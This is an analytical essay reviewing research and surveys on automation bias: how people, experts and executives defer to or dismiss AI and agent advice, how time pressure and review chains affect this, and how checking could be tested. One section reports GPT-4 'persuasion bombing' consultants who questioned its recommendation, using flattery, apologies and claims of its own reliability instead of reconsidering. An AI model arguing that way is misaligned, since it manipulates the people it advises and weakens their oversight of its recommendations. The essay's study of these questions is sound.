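Reviewing an agent's proposal is more like checking someone else's work than answering a question from scratch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers did this kind of checking. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included deliberate errors. About half the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to reject it.

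Workers who had to supply a figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, as the researchers had predicted. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy did not suffer. They handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. That can still matter a lot to a company, because adopting a harmful migration and turning down a useful one have different consequences.

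A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers had no clear effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also had no clear effect, which suggests that people don't quickly learn from a few examples how far to trust an AI. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the workers surveyed a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

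The kind of error mattered even more. Workers caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. An agent's mistake about a database is more likely to resemble the rule errors. The proposal may have every price right and still be wrong about how the system will behave when a famous band's tickets go on sale.

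Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment doesn't show how many errors the suggestions caused. People reading the tables alone might have misunderstood the same rules.

### Arguing with the model

A manager who doubts a proposal can ask the agent to defend it. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when 72 BCG consultants tried this with GPT-4. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and the researchers analysed all 4,339 of their prompts.

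When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 responded with more supporting figures. If they pressed further, it apologised, praised them and promised to be open, but didn't change its conclusion. When they challenged it again, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own reliability and references to what "we" had worked out together. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

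The finding is worrying because these professionals were right not to accept the answer on sight. But Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, so the study is evidence of how GPT-4 argued, but much weaker evidence of whether its arguments persuaded them.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may respond differently. He doubts, too, that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may have been entitled to defend its choice, since a good adviser shouldn't abandon a sound recommendation just because the client objects. The ticket company's head of engineering would have the same difficulty, because a bad proposal, if well defended, can look like a good one to someone who has only the conversation to go on. Checking last month's load test would be a better way to tell them apart than asking the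 agent another question.

### How a manager comes to defer

These experiments suggest a sequence of steps, some much better supported by evidence than others. If the head of engineering opens the agent's proposal before working out what the company needs from a database, they have no independent view to compare it with. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people rely more on an AI's recommendation if they see it before forming a view. People who form their own view first tend to use the advice more appropriately and decide more accurately. Forming a view first isn't complete protection, because the managers in the Nvidia experiment had all written down a forecast before they talked to ChatGPT.

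The proposal is well written, and the head of engineering takes this as a sign that whoever or whatever produced it understands databases. Shaw and Nave rely heavily on this step, but it has the least direct support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. Marcoccia and colleagues also can't say whether their participants trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once they had an answer, or stopped doubting because the answer read well. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the emissions workers saw only one number in a stock sentence, with no argument, and still approved many wrong figures.

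The manager then becomes as certain as the agent appears to be. In the puzzle and film experiments, participants' confidence rose even though much of the advice was wrong. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) summarises consistent evidence from a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey found an association and relied on people's accounts of their own habits, so it doesn't show that confidence in AI made anyone think less.

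Finally, rejecting the proposal takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to give reasons and perhaps produce an alternative plan at short notice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's answer when it is harder to verify. The emissions experiment also supports this, though the effect was small.

People can also ignore an AI because using its advice takes too much effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a field study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists found reconciling the AI's findings with their own so demanding that they stopped using the AI's findings in their final judgements.

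Whether people dismiss an AI's advice or defer to it may depend on which saves them more effort. A radiologist has to read the scan with or without the AI, so ignoring it saves work. A head of engineering who has no migration plan would have to write one to reject an agent's recommendation, and approving is easier when the agent has already attached the necessary commands. No experiment described here tests this comparison.

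### Experts doing their own work

Most of the participants so far had little reason to care about the task and no special knowledge of it. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that this explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. They compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and found evidence of automation bias in nine and no evidence in four. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others asked experts to do something outside their normal work.

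Three studies gave experts their own kind of task and still found automation bias, but it was much weaker. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on familiar tasks. The studies compared were few and differed in many other ways, so they can't establish that expertise made the difference. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that an experienced engineer would accept wrong advice as often as a student solving puzzles.

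Radiologists provide a strong counterexample. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
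|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The participants were radiologists reading the kind of image they read at work. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points among the most experienced radiologists and by 60 among the least experienced. Even the most experienced misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. However, the radiologists knew that their ratings were part of a study, and no patient was waiting for the result.

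Other medical studies also indicate that training helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that junior staff and people outside their specialism agreed with wrong advice more often. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, the odds of automation bias among better-trained residents were about a tenth of those among less-trained ones. The study had only 20 residents, so a larger one could easily produce a different figure.

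The result for people outside their specialism may matter most to the ticket company. Its head of engineering may have spent fifteen years with the current database and never used the one the agent recommends. Assessing the proposal requires judging both databases, and such a manager would be close to a novice in the new one.

Using AI may also erode expertise. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites a study of doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations done without it. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

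Experts also reject AI advice they should accept. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so those who did would have done better on average by deferring to it more. Logg and colleagues' national security professionals made the same kind of mistake by giving little weight to any advice.

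### How often is the advice wrong?

In all these experiments, the AI gave bad advice far more often than a company would knowingly accept. It was wrong on three in ten of the later mammograms, about half the puzzles and nearly all the film questions.

In the puzzle results, nearly half of the advice that people followed was wrong. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had consulted and followed it at the same rates, only about 4% of the advice they followed would have been wrong. The share would have fallen because the chatbot made far fewer errors, even though people were just as bad at noticing them.

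Current AI models are also better advisers than those in several of these experiments, and they now beat experienced people at some business tasks. Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde held a forecasting tournament on 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. According to Michigan Ross, Csaszar's business school, the models made 870 comparisons between pairs of projects, and the researchers compared the models' rankings with the predictions of 346 managers and three investors. All the projects began after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes from that data. NYU Stern, Peterson's school, reports that the leading models significantly outperformed the experienced people.

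The tournament is a useful counterweight to the Nvidia experiment because it had 30 outcomes rather than one. A manager who had deferred to one of the better models would have gained by it. But picking winners on Kickstarter is a different skill from choosing a database for a particular company, so a model's good record at the first doesn't establish that it would do well at the second.

More accurate advice doesn't make people better at catching the remaining errors, and it may make them worse, because someone who rarely sees an error has less reason to look for one. In Skitka's flight simulation, the aid was right 94% of the time, but students often followed its instructions when they were wrong.

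These experiments are therefore best at measuring the chance that a person catches bad advice, which is d in the rule for deciding whether to check. The ticket company assumed that its two senior engineers would catch 60% of serious errors, which made their review worth $30,000. If they did only as well as the very experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions (45.5%), the review would be worth $22,750. At the emissions workers' rate of 31% for errors of understanding, it would be worth $15,500. If the engineers rejected wrong advice only about 20% of the time, as people who consulted the puzzle chatbot did, it would be worth $10,100, barely more than the $10,000 it costs.

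These rates come from other tasks. Two engineers with a day to evaluate the database should do better than a student solving a puzzle, but only if they use the day to test it rather than read the agent's argument for it.

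## Does time pressure increase deference?

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a time limit made people much worse at the puzzles, but they did not adopt more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on the chatbot more, reasoning that people who are short of time think less carefully and so find it attractive to take its answer.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The experiment used the same kind of puzzles and the same rigged chatbot as the first. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle, with a countdown, and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could consult the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles, and the other measured how well they did alone.

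| | No time limit | 30 seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| People consult the chatbot | 53.9% of puzzles | 49.9% of puzzles |
| People who consult it follow right advice | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| People who consult it follow wrong advice | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| People answer correctly with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| People answer correctly without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

To adopt wrong advice, a person has to consult the chatbot and then follow it, so we multiply the two rates. People adopted wrong advice on about 40% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong when they had no time limit (0.539 × 0.746), and on about 36% when they had one (0.499 × 0.723). This assumes that people consulted the chatbot equally often whether it would be right or wrong, which is reasonable because they couldn't know in advance.

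The same calculation for correct advice gives a larger fall, from about 43% to 34%, so if anything the countdown reduced people's use of correct advice more than their use of wrong advice. The difference may be due to chance, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit affected the two differently.

Under time pressure, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points when the chatbot was available and by about 14 when it wasn't, so most of the drop would have happened without any AI. Some of the drop came from participants running out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered puzzle as wrong.

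The chatbot may even have been more useful to people in a hurry. Shaw and Nave compared the 315 participants who consulted it at least twice with the 170 who did so once or never. Without a time limit, the regular users got 80.0% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, while the others got 51.5% right overall, so the chatbot had to be right about 52% of the time for its regular users to do as well as the others. Under the countdown, those three figures fell to 71.3%, 12.1% and 34.0%, and the chatbot had to be right only about 37% of the time. People chose how often to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a mediocre adviser is still more useful to someone who has no time to work out the answer.

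### Where the 12-point figure comes from

Some press reports give a different impression. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that the 30-second timer reduced people's tendency to correct the faulty AI by 12 percentage points. A reader could take this to mean that 12% more people deferred to the AI.

The figure matches an analysis in the January 2026 version of Shaw and Nave's paper that pools all three experiments. It covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and the chatbot was wrong. People could then follow the chatbot, reject its answer and find the right one, or reject its answer and still get the puzzle wrong. Time pressure cut the share of successful corrections by about 12 points, to 6.2%, but raised the share of failed corrections by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The share of cases in which people followed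 the chatbot therefore rose by only about 4 points.

In this analysis, people under time pressure followed the wrong advice 80% of the time (calculated by subtraction), compared with 72.3% in the experiment's own results. The two analyses may treat unanswered puzzles differently.

Shaw and Nave conclude from the pooled data that time pressure increased cognitive surrender. They estimate that it roughly tripled the odds that a person would follow wrong advice rather than correct it. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, where 1 means no effect. The comparison also leaves out people who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong, so the odds would rise if hurried people rejected the chatbot's advice just as often but solved fewer puzzles on their own.

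A company cannot prevent every bad hurried decision by warning staff about trusting AI. The ticket company's head of engineering might distrust the agent's choice of database, reject it, and hastily pick another that is just as unsuitable.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues asked 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. More than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and wrong by varying amounts on the others.

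One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. They recorded automation bias when an expert who had been correct alone gave an incorrect answer after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it.

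The time limit seemed to make these errors larger. The experts' answers were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with one. Both groups are small and their errors vary widely, so a few very bad estimates could account for much of the difference. The researchers did not test it for significance.

The 7% rate is also hard to compare with the puzzle results because it is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and there was no bad advice to follow. On the other hand, experts don't give the same estimate twice, so some might have crossed the 25% line the second time without AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so how many is unknown.

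Rosbach and colleagues found firmer evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. Their measure of weight on advice, adjusted so that it always falls between 0 and 1, averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In a separate statistical model, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports weights of 0.49 and 0.55, but it is an earlier paper on the same experiment, so it does not add independent evidence. It also reports that the experts' confidence barely changed, averaging 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

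More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Each step up a four-step experience scale, from under 5 years to over 15, was associated with giving the AI's advice about 0.06 less weight. The countdown raised that weight by roughly the same amount. People who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI less.

Whether the extra reliance was a mistake is less clear. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, while the AI's estimates were just as good as before. A person whose own judgement has become worse should give more weight to an adviser whose judgement hasn't. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight is roughly

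weight on AI = (expert's error)² ÷ [(expert's error)² + (AI's error)²]

Suppose the AI was exactly as accurate as an unhurried expert. The best weight to give its advice would then be 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, a rise as large as the one Rosbach and colleagues measured. A rise in deference under time pressure is therefore not enough to establish over-trust. The AI's real accuracy may have been different, so this example doesn't prove that the experts got the balance right.

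The overall results also favour using the AI. Experts who had both the AI and a countdown were off by 12.2 points on average, slightly less than the same experts working alone without a countdown. But experts switched sides of the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, and those switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. An AI can make estimates more accurate on average and still introduce more mistakes than it corrects at the threshold used to make a decision. A manager who uses an agent's savings estimate to decide whether a migration clears a fixed threshold could have the same problem.

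### Which answer comes first

Earlier experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance on AI. This may be partly because they differed in whether people saw the advice before or after forming their own view.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of weaker or wrong recommendations that participants adopted.

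In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. The timers did not significantly increase over-reliance. But people who had worked with a timer kept up their faster pace after it was removed, so the blocks without timers did not show how unhurried people behave.

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, over-reliance rose from 41% without timers to 59% with them. Among those who had to give their own answer first, it rose only from 36% to 44%.

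This is the clearest evidence here that time pressure can increase deference to bad advice, but the scores of people who saw the recommendation first fell only slightly, from 77% without timers to 74% with them, partly because a weaker medicine still earned half marks. The scores of people without any AI fell from 66% to 51%. The timers also cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 for those who saw the recommendation first, enough for a person to treat about 29 aliens in the 20-minute session instead of 16. A clinic with a long queue might accept slightly worse decisions in return for treating more patients. The ticket company is choosing only one database, so it can't make up for a bad choice by making more decisions.

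Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI when they had longer to make their final decision. This result seems opposite because participants had answered once before they saw the AI's suggestion and generally stuck to that answer, so having little time to reconsider gave them less chance to be persuaded.

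Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people may rely less on automation when time is short. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. The shorter time hurt their performance both when they had no automated aid and when the aid gave its advice before they looked, but not when the advice came after their own inspection.

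A plausible explanation is that people who run out of time keep the answer they already have, whether that is an AI recommendation they read first or a view they formed themselves. Swaroop and colleagues similarly suggest that hurried people anchor on an AI's recommendation and stop adjusting too early. This explanation would also account for the pathology results, since the experts had made their own estimates weeks earlier, while the AI's was on the screen. In the puzzle experiment, people saw the advice only if they asked for it, and asking used up some of their 30 seconds.

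One of Swaroop and colleagues' results fits less well with the idea that time pressure increases deference. Another group received advice before answering some puzzles, after answering others, and not at all on the rest, in random order. Their over-reliance was 50% without timers and 44% with them.

In work on older kinds of automation, the value of extra reliance depends on the quality of the aid. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people looking for targets in a simulated drone mission relied more on an automated aid when they were short of time. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to plan simulated missile strikes and changed the time requirements towards the end of the mission. Under time pressure, people used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how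 they approached the problem. Frequent use of an agent before a deadline is therefore poor evidence that its users have stopped thinking about the problem.

### A countdown, an outage and a quarterly deadline

In almost all this research, people make a single small judgement under a time limit. Managers more often face an outage or a deadline weeks away, and there are reasons to expect people to behave differently in each.

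During an outage, everyone can see that waiting costs money. Suppose the ticket company's website fails during a major sale and loses $3,000 a minute, and an agent recommends undoing that morning's software update. A ten-minute review would cost $30,000. If engineers can undo the update safely and will know within a minute whether the site has recovered, trying the fix is the quickest way to check the recommendation. If the agent instead recommends permanently deleting a damaged table of orders and rebuilding it, the review is worth $30,000 to avoid losing customers' purchases. The missile-planning simulation resembles an outage more than the puzzles do, but none of these experiments tested software engineers during an outage.

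A quarterly deadline leaves plenty of time to think. The head of engineering can reread the agent's proposal and discuss it with colleagues, but there may not be time to gather new evidence, such as by testing the new database for three weeks or running a trial with one concert venue. A manager could spend two days on the decision and still have only the agent's figures to go on. This wouldn't look like haste, and an experiment with a 30-second countdown can't reproduce this kind of time pressure.

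Other work also competes for attention at the end of a quarter, which is the condition under which the 2010 review of automation research found complacency. Rosbach and colleagues similarly note of their own study that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock on each one.

A longer deadline could increase or reduce deference. It gives people time to form their own view, which should make them harder to sway. But it also gives a team time to build budgets and staffing plans around the agent's proposal, which makes it awkward to reject. None of the experiments described here tested a deadline of weeks.

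### How to test a quarterly deadline

A good test would use real architecture decisions, and the researchers would know which advice was bad. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw's advice for such studies, which is to give people a real AI they can consult or ignore and to control its accuracy only on the point being studied. A written scenario with a made-up AI answer would not show whether people choose to consult the AI or what they ask it.

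The researchers could collect decisions that companies made a few years ago, along with the code, bills and test results available at the time. Experienced engineering leads from other companies would then make each decision afresh, alongside their normal jobs. An agent with access to the same material would answer their questions freely, but its main recommendation would be sound in some cases and contain a serious flaw in others. Before the experiment began, independent engineers would confirm that a competent engineer could find each flaw with a day's testing.

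Each participant would be randomly assigned either three days or three weeks. A comparison group would make the same decisions without an agent, because the puzzle experiment showed that a general loss of accuracy can easily look like deference. Half of those with the agent would record their own preference before seeing its recommendation, to test whether the order matters as much over weeks as it seems to over seconds.

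Participants would earn more for good decisions and pay a stated charge for lateness. The researchers would then know the cost of delay and could use the rule for when checking is worthwhile to identify which checks were worth making. They would also record what participants did, such as whether they ran a test, called a colleague or asked for more time. A skipped check would count as over-trust only if it had been worth making.

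Such a study would be expensive because it would need many participants. Suppose people with three weeks accepted 40% of the flawed proposals and people with three days accepted 55%. If each person judged one flawed proposal, the researchers would need about 340 people, half in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. The comparison group would add more. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 participants, partly because practising experts are hard to recruit.

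A study of live decisions would need a different design, since no company would agree to receive deliberately bad advice about its own database. But some companies might agree to randomise whether a non-urgent decision is due this quarter or next. Engineers who didn't know the deadline or the agent's recommendation could then judge each choice on the evidence available at the time, and check how the system was running a year later.

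## What pushes organisations to approve agents' proposals

Most experiments on AI advice study people individually. In a company, several people may handle a proposal before anyone approves it, and each can assume that another has checked it. Suppose the ticket company's head of engineering needs the chief executive's signature to change databases. Two engineers write up the agent's proposal as a paper, the head of engineering condenses the paper into a slide, and the chief executive signs.

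### From draft to approval

The agent's draft compares the current database with the one the agent recommends. It leaves out a third supplier and a one-year extension of the current contract. Engineers who start by editing the draft may never add these options, in which case the draft becomes the default without anyone choosing it.

Companies use AI to write proposals and assessments. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 75% of the wholesale firms in one survey used it to produce contracts and proposals, although the survey included only 60 technology executives across all the industries covered. BCG says its agent for executive committees prepares a memo-level assessment before a meeting and updates it during the discussion. BCG argues that sharing the same evidence limits bias, because no department can bring only the figures that suit it. But if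 that evidence contains a mistake, everyone in the room may start from it. Laboratory studies suggest that people rely more on advice they see before forming a view, but it is conjecture that a draft would influence a company in the same way over several weeks.

The engineers may then present the draft as their own work. In a survey for WalkMe, which sells AI software to companies, 32.5% of 2,037 working US adults admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). This is field evidence that people do this, but a respondent could have been referring to a single email, and respondents were not asked about architecture proposals.

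Hiding the agent's role could make the chief executive less careful or more so. Someone who thinks two engineers wrote the plan will probably assume they considered the alternatives. But the agent's name might give the plan extra authority. Dataiku (2025), which sells software for building and governing AI, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of data leaders at large companies, and 69% said AI's business suggestions carried more weight than those of human colleagues.

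A proposal can lose its assumptions as people shorten it. Suppose an agent predicts a 30% saving if the company commits to a new supplier for three years, and 12% if it doesn't. The engineers mention the commitment on page six of their report, but the slide lists only "30% lower hosting costs". Nobody has lied, but the chief executive is now approving the saving without knowing that it depends on a three-year commitment.

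None of the surveys described here follows a proposal through successive summaries, so this step is conjecture. The nearest thing to evidence is a comment by Brian Elliott, a former Slack executive who co-wrote a survey report for Charter, a workplace research and media company. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is very good at producing an executive summary but not necessarily at solving the specific problem in front of an employee. He also described technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and expect their teams to quickly turn it into a working product.

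Adding signatures can reduce the amount of checking a proposal gets, because each reviewer may rely on the others. As an invented example, suppose three people or groups have handled a proposal by the time the chief executive signs it. Each would catch 60% of serious errors in a proper review, and they miss errors independently. If all three review it properly, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, of serious errors. If each relies on the others and does a proper review only one time in three, each catches 20%, and together they miss about 51%. A single reviewer who knew that nobody else would look, and so always did a proper review, would miss 40%.

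Some field evidence suggests that organisations check agents' proposals incompletely. Only 19% of the data leaders in Dataiku's survey always required agents to "show their work" before approval, though the other 81% may often have asked for it. Some organisations have removed the human decision. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed by EY (2026) and Oxford Economics said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had ways to monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

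Companies also hold agents back. In the Dataiku survey, 52% of data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent because its explanations weren't good enough. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% of 1,667 senior executives had seen governance, risk or compliance work delay action by AI. Both results concern deploying agents rather than accepting particular recommendations, but they don't suggest that large companies approve everything.

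### What leaders say

Five surveys appear often in discussions of executives and AI: Dataiku's, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core*, SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0* and a survey of human resources and business leaders by the consultancy Deloitte. Each has a sponsor or publisher that sells related products or services.

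| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku | 812 data leaders at large companies in eight countries, August 2025 | 19% always require agents to show their work before approval | Software for building and governing AI |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | 603 Harvard Business Review readers involved in technology decisions, July 2025 | 6% say their organisation fully trusts agents with core processes | Software that connects and controls agents; cloud services |
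| Deloitte | More than 9,000 leaders in 89 countries, with extra surveys of executives, for its 2026 report | 60% of executives regularly use AI to support decisions; 5% of respondents think they lead in managing this | Consulting |
| SAP | 300 US executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | 44% would override a decision they had planned because of AI insights | Business software and data management |
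| Confluent | 200 UK chief executives, founders and other senior leaders | 62% use AI to make their decisions | Software that supplies data in real time |

Dataiku's *94% of UAE Data Leaders Admit They Can’t Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025) reports that 72% of the 100 respondents in the United Arab Emirates would trust an agent to make autonomous decisions without explaining them. Dayanand, in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, reports instead that 72% of all 800 executives Dataiku surveyed would approve critical decisions by agents even when they couldn't review the reasoning. Dataiku's worldwide press release doesn't include that figure, so the broader claim needs caution.

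If the figure belongs only to the Emirates, it represents 72 people rather than about 585. The worldwide share may be similar, but neither release reports it. The Emirates would also be unrepresentative of the other seven countries, because data leaders there were the least worried about losing their jobs if AI failed to bring measurable gains. Letting an agent decide alone is also different from approving its recommendation after reading it.

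Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked respondents which description best fitted their organisation's current level of trust in agents. The 6% figure counts those who said their organisation fully trusted agents to handle core processes on their own from end to end, for example from finding a supplier to paying it, which is a stricter standard than the headlines reflect. Another 43% said their organisation trusted agents with limited or routine tasks, 39% chose supervised uses or complex work outside the core, and only 8% said their organisation didn't trust agents for business operations at all.

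SAP published two versions of another result. According to its press release, 74% of executives place more confidence in AI's advice than in that of family and friends. SAP's *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), an infographic about the same survey, compares AI's business advice with that of colleagues and friends. An executive might reasonably prefer AI's business advice to a relative's, but preferring it to the finance director's is a bigger step.

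Sources also describe Confluent's main figure differently. The company's own page says 62% of leaders use AI to make their decisions, while Finance Derivative's *UK bosses can’t make decisions without AI* says that 62% use it for most of their decisions. In the same survey, 59% still often relied on gut instinct. Finance Derivative also reports that 70% second-guessed themselves when AI disagreed with them. This could be a sign of deference, but a careful person should also think again when a well-informed adviser disagrees. DIGIT reports that 46% would rely on AI's advice over their colleagues', which is better evidence of deference, although they were predicting their own behaviour.

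The whole Confluent survey may be unreliable, because 85% of leaders in it also said they wanted to hire a dedicated data streaming engineer, a specialist in the kind of technology Confluent sells. Either the sample was unusual or the questions encouraged that answer. Henri also notes in *The Cognitive Outsourcing Problem* that Confluent's proposed remedy for reliance on AI is real-time data streaming.

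A sponsor can profit from reports of too much trust or too little. Dataiku can offer explanations and oversight to companies that trust agents blindly. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, names Workato and Amazon Web Services as sponsors of the 603-person survey. Workato uses the 6% figure to argue that companies need its software before they can trust agents. Sponsors choose the questions and publicise the results that help them, so an isolated percentage is weak evidence of how much executives trust AI, even if the answers are true.

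Comparisons within one survey are more useful because everyone answers the same question. Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work. According to Peck, 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers below executive level said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees who managed nobody. The gap is therefore between people who manage others and people who don't. Peck also notes that Charter measured what people said about trust, not whether they followed AI's advice in important decisions.

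### How low trust and high approval can both be true

A company can limit what an agent does and still accept nearly everything it recommends. The ticket company's head of engineering must sign every change, so the company could truthfully say that it doesn't fully trust agents with core processes and still approve 98 of its agent's 100 proposals. The signature rule determines who can approve a change, but it doesn't make that person refuse more often.

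PYMNTS found this division between advice and action in its survey of 60 executives. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. None let agents act with full autonomy. Yet wholesale firms used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey. A firm that forbids an agent to change its database can still let the agent write the recommendation that a manager approves.

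People may also act against their doubts, as Skitka's students did. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives, conducted in February and March, that shows a similar pattern. Confidence in deploying agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31% in a year, but 83% still planned to put agents into full production in 2026. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents played some part in their organisations' decisions, while 66% trusted them.

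Eighty per cent of the chief executives said they questioned or challenged AI's outputs, and 51% required human approval for business-critical decisions. These answers are reassuring only if the executives check outputs against other evidence, rather than just arguing with the agent as the BCG consultants did with GPT-4.

An organisation can also have good reason to approve most of an agent's proposals without fully trusting it, if most of them are good. None of these surveys recorded how many recommendations companies approved or how many of those were wrong. They make high approval rates plausible, but they can't show that companies approve too many recommendations.

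### Targets, rivals, investors and job cuts

When a company rewards people for using agents, turning down an agent's proposal may count against them even if they were right to do so. Some companies have measured success in roughly this way. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) quotes Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, as saying that in its first year with agents the company was "all about counting agents". Andy White of Salesforce, which both sells and uses agents, said his company had pursued too much at once.

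Both companies later moved to fewer or more focused uses. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan says it judged agents by business results from the start, and now uses them in about ten areas. These accounts show that companies have tried to raise their counts, but nobody at Kyndryl or Salesforce said that a manager had approved a bad proposal in order to do so. Dataiku's respondents in the Emirates gave more direct evidence of pressure, as 32% said someone had asked them to approve an AI initiative that made them uncomfortable. They didn't say how often they agreed.

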